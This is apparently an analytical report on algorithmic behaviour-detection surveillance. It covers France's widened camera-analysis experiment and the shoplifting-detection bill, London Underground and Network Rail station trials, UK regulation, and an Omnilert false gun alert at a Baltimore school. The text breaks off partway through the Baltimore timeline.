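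The change to the "events" row is short but important. The 2023 law named three kinds of event, none of which included political marches. The new text adds "events" without specifying a kind. The Conseil d'État noted that the events and places covered include some where people worship, demonstrate or express opinions. It accepted this because the rules on installing cameras stay the same, facial recognition remains excluded and the software may still report only predefined events linked to serious risks. However, those predefined events include crowd movement and excessive density, and a large march is likely to produce both even when nothing is wrong.

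The ministerial list is the bigger extension. It can include places exposed to serious risk "permanently", by their nature, and others exposed because of exceptional circumstances. In an opinion of 12 March 2026, which the Conseil d'État endorsed, CNIL wanted the minister to justify individually each place without a permanent risk, instead of adding a general category. The July text does not include that requirement. It does not define "surroundings" either, so the number of streets covered will depend on how the minister and the prefects interpret the word.

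La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) focuses on the three-month authorisations, which prefects can renew for as long as the threat lasts. The loss of a natural end date matters more than the move from one month to three, which is fairly minor because it means four decisions a year instead of twelve. A concert ends, but a prefect could renew an authorisation for a railway station or a place of worship for years on the same grounds.

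For permanently exposed sites, the July text let the software run beyond three months, for as long as the cameras' permit, which can last up to five years. La Quadrature, writing after the Constitutional Council's ruling, does not mention this longer period. The Council may have struck it out, or La Quadrature may have left it out of a short summary. If the rule is in force, a prefect could authorise the software at such a site once and not have to reconsider before the experiment ends, unless the risk disappeared first.

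Article 50 also delays the evaluation that the Games law had ordered only four months earlier. The July text moves the report to Parliament from 2027 to 2030.

Other parts of the same law also widen surveillance. Until now, police could keep number-plate records that matched no watchlist for 15 days and could not consult them. The bill that the Conseil d'État examined extended this to a year. Under the bill, police, customs and counter-terrorism intelligence staff could search all the records for the first month, and investigators would need a magistrate's permission after that. According to La Quadrature, the final law also lets the intelligence services analyse these movements with algorithms. The July text includes a second experiment with algorithmic cameras, lasting five years, in which cameras are mounted on road-maintenance vehicles and software may analyse the paths and speeds of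 passing traffic to warn of danger. The safety case for this experiment is much easier to accept than the case for the first.

### Function creep or a revised pilot

La Quadrature describes this as a "strategy of small steps", in which each law makes the technology a little more normal and prevents a real public debate. It adds that officials interpret "serious risk" very broadly, citing Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and matches of the football club Paris Saint-Germain. The human rights league LDH made a wider complaint about the previous step, the Games bill. In *Projet de loi « Jeux olympiques et paralympiques 2030 »* (2025), it warned that the bill's security articles, taken together, would seriously violate fundamental freedoms.

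The Swift example is weaker than it looks. The 2023 law was written for big concerts, and in August 2024 Swift's shows in Vienna were cancelled after the Austrian authorities uncovered a plot to attack them. The claim about public debate also goes too far. Parliament voted on the extension three times, the Constitutional Council blocked it once, and the text of each version was public. But each time, Parliament was comparing the new bill with the last law, and it never voted directly on whether French streets should have such software permanently.

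The main argument for continuing is that the first trial took place in poor conditions. During the debate on the Games bill, a speaker in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale argued that the evaluations had allowed no firm conclusions because the shortage of time had affected both the choice of products and how they were set up. Parliament had passed the rules for the 2024 Games only in 2023, and the speaker said that waiting again would lead to the same problems.

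This is a good argument for a second trial at events, with more time to prepare, and so for the renewal to 2027. It is a much weaker argument for adding permanently exposed buildings, which the first trial did not cover. A stadium has extra staff watching for trouble on match day, whereas a building under permanent surveillance would generate alerts every day, most of them false alarms.

The Conseil d'État also argued that extending the experiment to the end of 2030 would allow a better evaluation, especially as the wider scope would introduce new factors to assess. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since the government chose to widen the scope and the wider scope then helped to justify three more years. A cautious experimenter would normally finish testing the software at events before adding new kinds of site, or would at least evaluate the two separately, but the July text requires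 neither.

In the same opinion, the Conseil d'État warns, much as La Quadrature might, that governments often justify restrictions on liberty by citing exceptional circumstances or terrorism, then make them permanent or extend them in stages to other threats. It asks the government to review such powers as a whole, and adds that whether one restriction is constitutional depends partly on the others already in force. However, this passage is about the entire bill, and the Conseil d'État found no legal obstacle to the article on cameras.

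Function creep here means the spread of a system or legal power beyond the purposes, places or periods first given for it. Article 50 meets that definition for places and periods. The experiment was planned for 22 months but is now due to end more than seven and a half years after it began, and sites no longer need to be hosting an event to be included. This is still function creep even though Parliament acted openly, by amending a published law. That openness does make the change easier to trace and reverse.

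The 2027 renewal also looks like a good-faith revision of a pilot, because it followed an evaluation, kept the rules the same and set a date for another evaluation. But the 2026 expansion came before the renewed trial could have produced any results, and it postponed the evaluation that would have reported them, so the critics have the stronger argument about that step. The expansion's practical effect will depend largely on the minister's list, which was still unknown in September 2026. A list of a dozen especially threatened sites would be a modest extension, while one that included every large station and shopping centre would come close to general use.

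The software's permitted purpose has changed less. It may still look only for signs of terrorism or serious harm to people. La Quadrature reports that the joint committee of the two chambers rejected an amendment by the deputy Paul Midy to legalise software that detects shoplifting.

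## Shops: detecting theft from gestures

Between 2,000 and 3,000 French shops, out of about 300,000, use software that looks for shoplifting in their camera footage, although Parliament has never authorised it. The estimate comes from Midy's *améliorer la protection des commerçants grâce à l’usage d’outils numériques* (2026), the committee report on a bill to legalise the practice. The best-known supplier is Veesion, a French company founded in 2018. Farrant's *French supermarkets are turning to AI to catch shoplifters* (2026) gives the same range for Veesion's customers alone, so the national total is probably little more than the company's own count.

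### From a gesture to a clip on a phone

Veesion's software works with a shop's existing cameras. It uses action recognition to analyse how customers move their hands and bodies around the goods. According to Midy, such software would be of little use outdoors because it analyses the interaction between movements and products on shelves.

Sud Ouest (2024), a regional newspaper, described one alert in an 800-square-metre supermarket. The manager received a Telegram message reading "suspicious gesture close to the body", with a ten-second clip of a customer slipping a cheese into her coat. The security guard received the same clip and could wait to see whether she took the cheese out at the till. The software also checked footage from the shop's thirty or so cameras for people putting goods in bags, removing packaging or taking many items in quick succession. A manager near Paris told Farrant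 that some alerts show ambiguous gestures and the software works best at detecting concealment.

However, a shopper who puts a cheese in her own bag may still pay for it. In a submission to CNIL, Veesion (2022) said that its technology could not follow a particular customer, even one who had just stolen something. This protects privacy, but it also means that the software cannot connect a gesture in the dairy aisle with what happens at the till ten minutes later, so staff have to do that. If the shopper pays, the alert was a false alarm, even though the software identified the gesture correctly.

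Midy says that shopkeepers rarely do more than make sure the customer goes to the till, because they do not want trouble in the shop. He also told the committee that the software keeps no images and only sends a clip of a few seconds as an alert. Even if the software keeps none, a clip sent through a messaging app can stay on a phone until someone deletes it.

### Unscanned items at the till

Theft is easier to detect at self-checkouts. Everseen, an Irish company, sells software that compares what a camera sees at the till with what the till records. If an item moves from the basket to the bagging area without a matching scan, the system can ask the customer to try again or call an attendant.

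This software can compare the video with the till record, which a camera in an aisle cannot do. The attendant can also resolve an alert immediately by scanning the item. But a missed scan may be an honest mistake or the result of a damaged barcode, and the software can misidentify a customer's own bag or phone as merchandise. In 2020 a group of Walmart workers in the United States complained publicly that Everseen's system often flagged innocent behaviour and missed real theft. Their complaint does not establish how often the system was wrong, and the product may have improved in the six years since. A till camera also cannot detect a bottle that someone hid under a jacket at the back of the shop, which Veesion's software is meant to detect.

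### How often the alerts are right

Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of precision or recall for Veesion's product. The closest thing is CNIL's assessment, quoted in *Amendement N° 11* (Chatelain, Regol and colleagues, 2026). CNIL said it lacked sufficiently convincing evidence that the benefit to shopkeepers could justify the drawbacks of "the large number of false alerts". The quotation gives no figure for these alerts.

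Philippe Latombe, a deputy who opposed the bill, told Midy's committee that companies had abandoned trials of "connected" shops in Paris because of false positives, which required guards to step in every time. He named neither the companies nor the error rates. He also said that the Olympic software was used to detect crowds and density, so its results reveal little about how well software can detect small hand movements. That difference also weakens an argument made by opponents of the bill, who often cite the Olympic trial's mixed results as evidence against shop software.

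Many of the events that MoniTor missed in laboratory research involved people deliberately acting normally, including shoplifters, which is one reason to expect missed thefts in shops. A gesture detector is more likely than a general anomaly detector to catch a theft if the concealment is visible, but a practised thief will try to turn away from the camera while hiding the item.

As in the hypothetical shop with 10,000 visits, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most alerts concern innocent people. Low precision does less harm here than in some other settings because checking a clip takes seconds. A guard with nothing else to watch may accept ten false alerts for each theft. Chatelain's objection concerns the shopkeeper alone at the till, who keeps getting phone alerts while serving customers. The number of alerts per hour matters more to that shopkeeper than the precision, and neither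 figure is public.

### Who gets stopped

Veesion argues that its software is fairer than a guard. In its *Response to Public consultation n°10/2024 about Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), addressed to the board of European data-protection authorities, the company says the software carries no risk of discrimination by appearance because it analyses only gestures. Midy makes the same argument and adds that guards sometimes follow people around a shop because of their skin colour or clothes.

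The comparison with guards is reasonable, but the claim of "no risk" is too strong. A model trained to recognise gestures can still respond to other features of the image, such as skin tone, which changed some labels in the test of three action recognition models described earlier. Those were not Veesion's models, but they were also supposed to classify movement alone. Someone who keeps a hand in a coat pocket because of an injury, or carries shopping in a bag on a wheelchair, may also trigger more alerts than other customers.

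Bias can also return after the alert, when a guard chooses which of the flagged customers to approach. An audit would need to record both whom the software flags and whom the guards approach, preferably alongside what the same guards did before the shop installed the software. There seem to be no published figures of this kind. Jean-François Coulomme, another opponent, told the committee that such systems target poor people, homeless people and ethnic minorities wherever they are used, but he gave no figures for shops either.

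Well-documented cases of wrongful stops caused by gesture alerts are also hard to find, but this is only weak evidence that such stops are rare. A customer whom a guard watches all the way to the till may never learn about the alert, and a shop using unauthorised software has little reason to publish its mistakes.

### Whether theft falls

The figures cited in the French debate are large, but it is unclear how most of them were calculated. Élisabeth de Maistre, who supported the bill, and Élisa Martin, who opposed it, both cited figures in the committee debate recorded in Midy's report.

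| Measure | Claimed effect | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gesture software | 20–50% fewer thefts | Midy, from committee hearings |
| Gesture software | 30–50% fewer thefts | De Maistre |
| Gesture software in one supermarket | Losses of nearly €60,000 a year down by about half | The shopkeeper, quoted by Farrant |
| Mirrors in Lyon | 38% fewer thefts | Martin |
| Fewer blind spots in Toulouse | 22% fewer thefts in three months | Martin |
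| Securing a shop's "hot spots" | 55% lower losses | Martin, citing the consumer group UFC-Que Choisir |

When Cyrielle Chatelain asked how the shops behind Midy's range had been chosen, he replied that the numbers came from the hearings and that he would try to get details of the method. She worried that satisfied users are the ones who come forward. A second problem is that shopkeepers tend to buy anti-theft software after a bad year, so losses would often fall somewhat the following year even if the software did nothing. The count of thefts is also unreliable, because software that works will reveal thefts that nobody noticed before. Stock losses would be a better measure.

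Much the same doubts apply to Martin's figures for mirrors. The figures make mirrors an obvious comparison for testing the software, but they do not establish that mirrors work better. Midy called the software "mirror 2.0" because a mirror helps only when somebody is looking at it.

He said that better data exist in countries where the technology has been legal for years. He left them out because shops there may often also use facial recognition, which he thought would make the effect look larger than French shops could expect. This was sensible, but it leaves the French range without independent support. A retail chain could settle much of the question by installing the software in a random half of its shops and comparing stock losses after a year.

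### What theft costs

The retailers' case rests on thin margins. Midy, Marion and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement N° 844*, put losses from shoplifting at up to 4% of annual sales and average net margins at about 2%. They add that theft also empties shelves, demoralises staff and makes people feel unsafe in shops. In the committee debate, de Maistre said that only a tenth of shoplifting complaints lead to a conviction, and that many shopkeepers therefore stop reporting thefts.

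The comparison with margins needs some care because 4% is the upper end of the range, whereas 2% is an average. Net margin is also what remains after losses, so a shop with both figures still makes a profit, though it could make a good deal more if theft fell. That gives shops a strong reason to want less theft, even if most are not close to shutting down because of it.

National totals are less reliable. Perifem (2023), a retail trade federation, estimated lost sales at about €7 billion a year, while Veesion's 2022 submission put them at €5 billion. The interior ministry counted about 42,000 shoplifting offences in 2022. Dividing €7 billion by 42,000 gives about €167,000 per recorded theft, which is implausibly high for shoplifting. Either shops report a tiny fraction of thefts or the total includes other kinds of loss, and probably both.

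Opponents also say that small shops will never be able to afford the software, and Faucillon, K/Bidi and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement N° 26*, therefore call the aim of protecting them illusory. Midy answered that products cost around €20 a month. A Paris pharmacist told Farrant she paid €200 a month, or €2,400 a year, and estimated her savings at €4,000 a year, besides not having to hire a guard. Many small shops could afford even the higher price, so cost is one of the opponents' weaker arguments. Their stronger argument is that shops can use mirrors, better layouts and more staff without automatically analysing every customer.

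### The right to object

Most of the legal dispute concerns Article 21 of the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law. Veesion wants shops to rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require customers' consent. Article 21 lets a person object to processing on this basis for reasons relating to their own situation. The shop must then stop processing that person's data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. CNIL (2024), in guidance on public roads, stresses that people must be able to exercise this right effectively and at any time.

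A theft detector is of little use if people can opt out of it. CNIL therefore holds that a law must first set aside the right to object, as Article 23 of the GDPR allows, and add safeguards. One of its officials repeated this position in *Nacera Bekhat, CNIL* (Baqué, 2025), referring to systems that analyse behaviour across all or nearly all of a shop. A self-checkout camera raises less difficulty, provided that a customer who objects can use a staffed till.

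In 2022 Veesion said an opt-out was quite feasible, for example through a button at the entrance or a QR code that switched off the camera anonymously. It also argued that the right to object is not absolute, and that a shop's security can be a compelling reason to refuse an objection. By 2024 it was also arguing that thieves would not want to draw attention to themselves by opting out, and that CNIL had no evidence to the contrary.

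The last point has some merit, since many thefts are probably unplanned. But for the proposed opt-out to exempt one customer, the software would have to recognise that person on every camera, and Veesion promises not to track people this way. If the button instead switched off the camera's analysis, one objection would exempt everyone in the aisle. The company's fallback, allowing shops to refuse objections, would make the system workable but leave customers with very little of their right to object.

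CNIL also examined Veesion's product and, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° 7*, found that the technology did not meet the GDPR's conditions. Veesion asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to suspend this finding. The court's urgent-applications judge refused on 21 June 2024 (case 495153).

The refusal left the finding in force but did not finally settle whether the software is illegal. An urgent-applications judge makes quick, provisional decisions and can refuse a suspension for reasons such as a lack of urgency. La Quadrature du Net links to this order when it says the Conseil d'État has declared such software illegal, which overstates the decision.

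A ruling on cameras at school entrances in Nice went further. According to the Conseil d'État's *Nice* announcement, the internal security code permits video surveillance in public spaces but does not authorise algorithms to analyse the images systematically and automatically. The ruling concerned a municipality, but shop cameras also operate under permits issued through that code, so the same reasoning could well apply to them.

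### The retail bill

Midy's bill originally offered shops a permanent authorisation to use the software for the safety of people and property. After hearing from CNIL, ministries, retailers and software makers, he proposed rewriting it as an experiment modelled on the Olympic one. De Maistre tabled several identical amendments, and the committee adopted the rewrite on 28 January 2026. The Assemblée nationale passed it on 16 February. The main terms, in the Sénat's *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l’utilisation par les commerçants d’outils d’analyse* (2026), were these:

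- The experiment would end on 31 December 2027, instead of in 2031 as the committee had proposed.
- Shops particularly exposed to theft could use the software, only in real time and only to prevent theft.
- A prefect would have to authorise each use, after an assessment of its benefits and risks.
- The software could not process biometric data, and an alert could not by itself justify a decision about a person.
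- The shop would have to inform customers beforehand and keep a register of what followed each alert.
- Nobody could use the shop's footage to train models.

The register would supply some of the missing evidence on stops, though the bill did not require shops to record who was stopped. The training ban addresses a real fear that vendors would train their models on footage of shoppers without paying them. It would also stop vendors from making a model more accurate by retraining it on each camera's footage.

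The text did not expressly remove the right to object. The original bill would have let public authorities limit that right, but the rewritten version dropped the clause and said that the GDPR applied. Midy thought a right to object would be impractical and preferred to warn customers at the door, so that they could go elsewhere. Going elsewhere is easy in central Paris but much harder in a village with one grocer and one pharmacy. The government could perhaps have excluded the right in the implementing decree. Otherwise, the law would have left the main legal dispute unresolved.

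The constitutional position was also uncertain. The Constitutional Council had approved the Olympic experiment partly because a risk to property alone could not justify its use. Midy narrowed his bill to theft because he thought protecting people raised too many complications. This made the purpose more precise but removed the kind of purpose the Council had already accepted. He replied that people cannot avoid public space but can choose whether to enter a shop, an argument the Council has not had to rule on.

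Several opponents objected to the bill's origins. Latombe said members had filed identical texts in both chambers on the same day, and suggested that Veesion had inspired or even written them. Veesion's involvement would be a reason to check its figures carefully, but it would not make the bill wrong.

The bill stalled after its first vote, so Midy and his colleagues proposed the same text as an amendment to the RIPOST bill, which the Assemblée adopted in July 2026. The joint committee of the two chambers then removed the amendment, so the final law left out shops, though it widened the use of behaviour detection in public places. The amendment had kept the original deadlines, with an evaluation due by 30 September 2027. This would have given the government little more than a year to issue a decree, certify products, authorise shops and gather results, and similar haste had also hampered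 the first Olympic trial.

### The same software in Britain

Midy names Britain and the United States as countries where such tools are legal. Britain is the more useful comparison because it kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU, including the right to object. But its Data Protection Act 2018 lets an organisation disregard an objection to the extent that honouring it would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. Britain therefore already has a general exception of the kind that CNIL says France must legislate for.

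British shops also use cameras to check for missed scans. In 2025 Tesco introduced overhead cameras at some self-checkouts that show customers a replay when an item does not seem to have scanned. Shoppers compared it to the video referee in football. The replay lets customers see the evidence and correct a mistake before anyone accuses them, whereas a Veesion alert goes only to staff.

British retailers need no equivalent of a prefect's permission to use gesture software, and no law requires them to publish a validation certificate or keep a register of what follows each alert. They must still justify the processing as necessary and proportionate, and tell customers about it. The French bill would have given French shops clearer permission than they have now, but with considerably more paperwork than British shops face.

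## London and British railways: station trials

From October 2022 to September 2023, Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, ran behaviour-detection software on the security cameras at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London. TfL began the project to prevent injuries, but more than half of the alerts were about unpaid fares. Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's railway and runs its largest stations, tested similar software and also used it to estimate passengers' age and sex. Neither operator needed a special law like the French one, because Britain regulates this software mainly through general data-protection law.

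### How the Willesden Green trial worked

The idea for the trial came from a supplier, Virgin Media O2, which in February 2021 showed TfL's customer safety group a system it had already delivered for Network Rail, according to *Smart Stations*, TfL's review of the trial. TfL released the review together with its data-protection assessment. TfL wanted a busy station with few staff and chose Willesden Green, where passengers made about 25,000 entries and exits a day before the pandemic. The station's cameras were analogue and about 20 years old. TfL blacked out the number of cameras in the released review, but a passage about a technical fault still mentions 24.

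TfL drew up a list of 77 possible uses and, with the station's staff, cut it to 11 groups, ranging from litter to weapons. Several rules were meant to find people at risk of suicide. The software raised an alert if someone sat on a bench for more than ten minutes, stood over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds or leaned over the platform edge. TfL based some of the time limits on how people had behaved before past suicide attempts on its network.

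Staff acted out many of the events to train the models. One employee walked down the stairs and fell over, and a police firearms officer carried a machete and a handgun around the closed station. The system counted these simulations as alerts, so all the totals are somewhat too high.

The station's supervisors received alerts on a computer or an iPad, with still images in which the software had blurred faces. They could mark each alert as valid and needing action, valid but needing no action, or invalid. This is a sensible way to separate useful alerts from merely correct ones, but TfL published only the share marked invalid.

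### What the alerts were about

The system generated over 44,000 alerts. It sent over 19,000 of them to supervisors, about 55 a day, and acknowledged the other 25,000 automatically.

| Trigger | Alerts | What TfL reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fare evasion | Over 26,000 | Not sent to station staff |
| Entry to closed areas | Over 7,000 | Very useful, but one gate also flagged train drivers doing their job |
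| Over the yellow line | 2,194 | More announcements telling passengers to step back |
| Long wait on a bench | 1,953 | A possible sign of suicide risk |
| Unfolded bicycles and e-scooters | 644 | Switched off after many false alerts |
| Stranded passengers | 127 | Alerts let staff help quickly |
| Unattended items | 76 | "Promising results" |
| Arms raised | 66 | No violence against staff reported during the trial |
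| Weapons | 6 | No real incidents |

Supervisors responded to just over 60% of the alerts sent to them and marked only 1% as invalid. The 1% figure would imply a precision of about 99%, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the review. If it refers to the alerts that staff answered, it comes to fewer than 120, but the bicycle and scooter trigger alone produced 644 alerts, and TfL switched it off because the software could not distinguish an e-scooter from a child's scooter. Supervisors presumably ignored many of the false alerts or marked them as needing no action.

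Some correct alerts were a nuisance too. The litter detector accurately found newspapers and paper cups, but its alerts annoyed staff so much that TfL disabled it. "Person on the floor" alerts helped staff find several passengers who had fallen, but also flagged rough sleepers and people begging at the entrances. TfL describes this as a chance to offer care, though the alerts could equally help staff move people on.

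TfL published no recall figure for any trigger. Its team watched hours of recordings to find fare evaders the software had missed, then retrained the models on those cases. Alerts rose sharply afterwards, so the early versions must have missed many fare evaders. For the same reason, the rise in fare alerts from 3,341 in May 2023 to 3,802 in June does not prove that more people were dodging fares.

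The weapons detector raised six alerts in a year, probably all from simulations, which suggests that false alarms were very rare. But nobody is known to have brought a visible weapon into the station, so the detector's recall in normal use is unknown.

Using the system was voluntary under an agreement with the unions, and 25 supervisors and managers tried it. Some answered alerts hours or even days late, so TfL set the software to close any alert left unanswered for an hour. Staff acknowledged only 36% of the safeguarding alerts, which included the suicide-risk triggers. A supervisor who glances at the screen and sees someone waiting for a train has little reason to press a button, so the low rate does not necessarily show neglect, but responding to alerts should not be optional in a system meant to save lives.

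Over 300 alerts led a supervisor to make an extra announcement about the yellow line, roughly one announcement for every seven yellow-line alerts. This is the best evidence of a practical benefit. The review does not compare injuries before and during the trial, or with another station, so it does not show whether the software achieved its original purpose.

### Raised arms as a substitute for aggression

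TfL wanted to detect aggression but had too little training footage, so it settled for detecting raised arms, which it describes as common in aggressive behaviour. *Test tube*, O'Malley's magazine article about the trial, gives the example of someone raising their hands in surrender, so the pose may identify the victim rather than the attacker.

An image shows whether someone's arms are raised, but aggression depends on what people are saying, what they intend and what happened a moment earlier. Passengers also raise their arms to wave, stretch or take off a rucksack, and a person can threaten someone quietly with both hands in their pockets. A better pose detector would find harmless raised arms more reliably and still miss quiet threats.

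The substitution also makes accuracy figures misleading. A supervisor who marks such an alert as valid may be confirming only that someone raised their arms, yet TfL's list of results still calls the trigger "Arms raised, acts of aggression". O'Malley reports some false positives but considers the workaround good enough. The trial could not establish that, because there was no reported violence against staff for the software to detect.

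Raised arms make more sense as a signal for help. TfL suggested that staff who felt threatened and could not reach a radio could raise their arms to alert the supervisor. The software would not need to infer a state of mind, because staff would have agreed in advance what the gesture meant. But the supervisor would still have to be looking at the screen, and about four in ten alerts went unanswered, so relying on this instead of a panic button would have been unwise.

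Sitting on a bench for ten minutes is also a proxy for something the camera cannot observe, and nearly all of the 1,953 people or simulated passengers behind those alerts were probably just sitting there. This proxy is easier to defend because TfL drew on past suicide attempts when it set the limits, and a mistake usually leads to an employee asking a passenger whether they are all right. Using it would be much harder to justify if the police responded to each alert.

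### From counting fare evaders to identifying them

At first TfL planned only to collect statistics on fare evasion. It agreed with the unions not to send alerts about it to station staff, who might be attacked if they confronted someone. The software blurred every face and deleted images after 14 days.

The system soon began flagging parents who went through the gates with their children. It had correctly detected two people passing together, but this was usually innocent, so TfL excluded anyone shorter than the gate. By then the system was producing over 300 fare alerts on some days, too many for the revenue team to check individually. TfL considered the detections accurate and had the system acknowledge them automatically.

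Towards the end of the first six months, TfL extended the trial for another six and changed its focus to persistent fare evaders. It removed the blurring from fare-evasion images and asked for tools to link incidents involving the same person and keep those images for longer than 14 days. The new process had several steps:

1. A member of staff who saw a repeat evader filed a report.
2. A revenue inspector looked for a matching alert and asked the employee to confirm that the images showed the same person.
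3. The inspector searched for other alerts showing that person and linked them.
4. If the linked alerts revealed a regular travel time, inspectors would wait at the station, stop the person and begin a prosecution.

TfL also discussed sharing images with the British Transport Police to find evaders' names and addresses. People did the matching, not facial recognition software, but they could still produce much the same record of when an identifiable passenger used the station over several weeks.

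The process produced no cases. Staff filed only a handful of reports, and the trial ended before TfL could do more.

This was a fairly mild form of function creep, a term that TfL's data-protection assessment defines in its glossary. Fare evasion had been on the list from the start, and TfL updated the assessment before identifying anyone. But the purpose changed from counting incidents to prosecuting people, and TfL, having promised to blur all faces, made an exception for the most common alert.

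The assessment was a weak safeguard in other ways. TfL's privacy team rated the risks to individuals as low partly because of the blurring, although, according to the same document, fare-evasion images would not be blurred. TfL answered "None" when asked which criminal-offence data the project would process, even though it planned to prosecute. It also acknowledged that passengers might not expect this use of the cameras and would have no control over it. Passengers had a legal right to object, but TfL thought an objection was unlikely to succeed.

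### Network Rail and the "customer emotion metric"

Network Rail's trials became widely known in June 2024, when the civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch obtained documents about eight stations, including Euston and Waterloo in London and Manchester Piccadilly (*UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts*, 2024). The software looked for trespassing, overcrowding and possible bicycle thieves, while other sensors checked for hazards such as slippery floors. FindBiometrics' *Amazon Rekognition Quietly Scanned Thousands of UK Train Travelers* reports that the documents listed 50 possible uses, though Network Rail did not try them all. Most stations had five to seven cameras or sensors, but Travel Tomorrow reports that up to 350 cameras were linked to the system at Leeds.

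The dispute was about a separate part of the project. A camera photographed passengers when they crossed a "virtual tripwire" near the ticket barriers, and the system sent the pictures to Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis software. Security Today's *UK train stations tested CCTV cameras with emotion recognition tech* quotes Network Rail as writing that a "customer emotion metric" might be used to measure satisfaction. The Press and Journal reported that Network Rail also hoped to "maximise advertising and retail revenue".

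Network Rail denied that any emotion analysis took place. In The Independent's *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions*, a spokesperson confirmed that the system had estimated passengers' sex and age range but said that this part of the programme had ended. The documents are consistent with the denial, since "potentially" describes a plan and not a result. But Rekognition can estimate emotion from the same picture, so only a record of the software's output could settle the matter. Big Brother Watch complained to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data-protection regulator, who seems not to have published a decision.

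Estimating passengers' age and sex is troubling even without estimating their emotions. An operator can plausibly argue that it must analyse everyone on a platform to find someone who has fallen onto the track. Photographing commuters' faces to sell better advertising is much harder to justify, especially when most of them have to pass through the barriers to get to work.

### What the operators have done since

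After the Willesden Green trial, TfL told O’Malley that it was considering a second phase, and that any wider use would depend on a full consultation with local communities and experts. By January 2025 it was running a narrower trial at Custom House, a Docklands Light Railway station. ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* describes software that detects people or objects on the rails, ignores trains, and alerts the control centre. TfL was looking for more sites for later that year.

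That is much easier to define and check than aggression. TfL does not appear to have published results from Custom House or announced a return to Willesden Green. Network Rail does not appear to have published accuracy figures for its trials either. Figures from its eight stations would have allowed a comparison between sites, which was not possible with a single station.

### The law in force

No British statute deals specifically with behaviour detection, so stations, like shops, come under the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018. TfL relied on "public task", the legal basis for work that is part of a public body's official functions.

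The law gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify someone. Under the 2018 Act, data on a person's body or behaviour count as biometric only if they allow or confirm that person's unique identification. TfL's software traced passengers' movements ten times a second, but TfL considered that it made no biometric measurements because it did not use the data to identify anyone. Software that estimates a stranger's mood could escape the stricter rules for the same reason, even though many people would find it more intrusive than having their name checked.

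In October 2022, the month the Willesden Green trial went live, the Information Commissioner's Office warned organisations against emotion-analysis technology, which it considered immature and liable to discriminate. It said it had not yet seen such technology develop in a way that satisfied data-protection law. The warning was not a ban, so the regulator would still have to investigate each use under the general rules.

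### The proposed framework

On 4 December 2025, the government opened a consultation on new legislation. Most of the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) is about facial recognition, but it includes a question on whether the law should also cover "inferential" technology, meaning software that analyses the body and its movements to infer things such as emotions or actions. The examples are detecting a lie in a polygraph test, a person who has collapsed, and someone pacing at a known suicide spot, in which case the software would alert a police station.

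These examples are too different for a single rule. Collapsing and pacing are visible actions, but lying is not, and pacing may or may not indicate suicidal intent. The Home Office asked whether to include them all but did not propose separate limits for emotions and actions. Its survey of 3,920 adults found broad support for police facial recognition, but this is poor evidence of what people think about software that infers their intentions.

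The Home Office initially proposed to regulate only law enforcement, including the British Transport Police and enforcement work by other public bodies. This would have excluded most of the Willesden Green trial, though it might have covered the plan to prosecute fare evaders. The legal charity JUSTICE (2026) wanted the law to cover any tool that infers information about people or profiles them for law enforcement, whichever public body uses it.

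*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September, called the existing law "patchy and confused". Its 20 recommendations included a ban on emotion inference, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026). The government had two months to reply but had not done so by 17 November.

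The government responded to its own consultation on 4 November. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), it promises a statutory framework for "law enforcement and other public bodies", which is wider than its original proposal and could include transport operators. The framework would cover biometrics, facial recognition and "similar technologies", a phrase broad enough to include behaviour detection, but the introduction to the response does not specify whether it includes software that infers emotions or actions.

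The accompanying announcement, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), adds that a new watchdog could seek an injunction to stop a police force using a technology. Any technology used by law enforcement would need independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. This would be an improvement for behaviour detection, which hardly anyone has audited, although the list omits disability. The Home Office also promises a separate code for businesses that use facial recognition against crime. As described, that code would not apply to shops that use gesture software.

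The changes now depend on a planned Police Reform Bill. It would cover law enforcement and limited safeguarding uses in England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). Which station systems are affected will depend heavily on the definitions. A ban on emotion inference, if the government accepted one, would stop a "customer emotion metric" but might not affect an alert about someone pacing near a platform edge, because the software measures only movement and a person infers the distress.

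## Gun alerts in American schools

On 20 October 2025, police officers with drawn guns handcuffed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Allen had been eating crisps, and software connected to the school's cameras had flagged a possible gun in his hand. Staff had cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the call that brought the officers. Nine months earlier, software from the same company, Omnilert, had raised no alert when a student opened fire at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee.

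### The alert at Kenwood

Omnilert's software searches footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that more than 600 schools in 50 districts use it. Baltimore County bought it in 2023 under a three-year, $2.6 million contract and had installed it in all its schools by the following spring.

Two sets of people are supposed to check a detection before the police respond. Omnilert's own monitoring staff look at detections that score above a threshold and forward the ones that might be real. The district's safety staff then validate or cancel each alert, and call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff receive the alerts and cancellations too, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement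 with the police that gives this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert's alert reached the district |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police liaison reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

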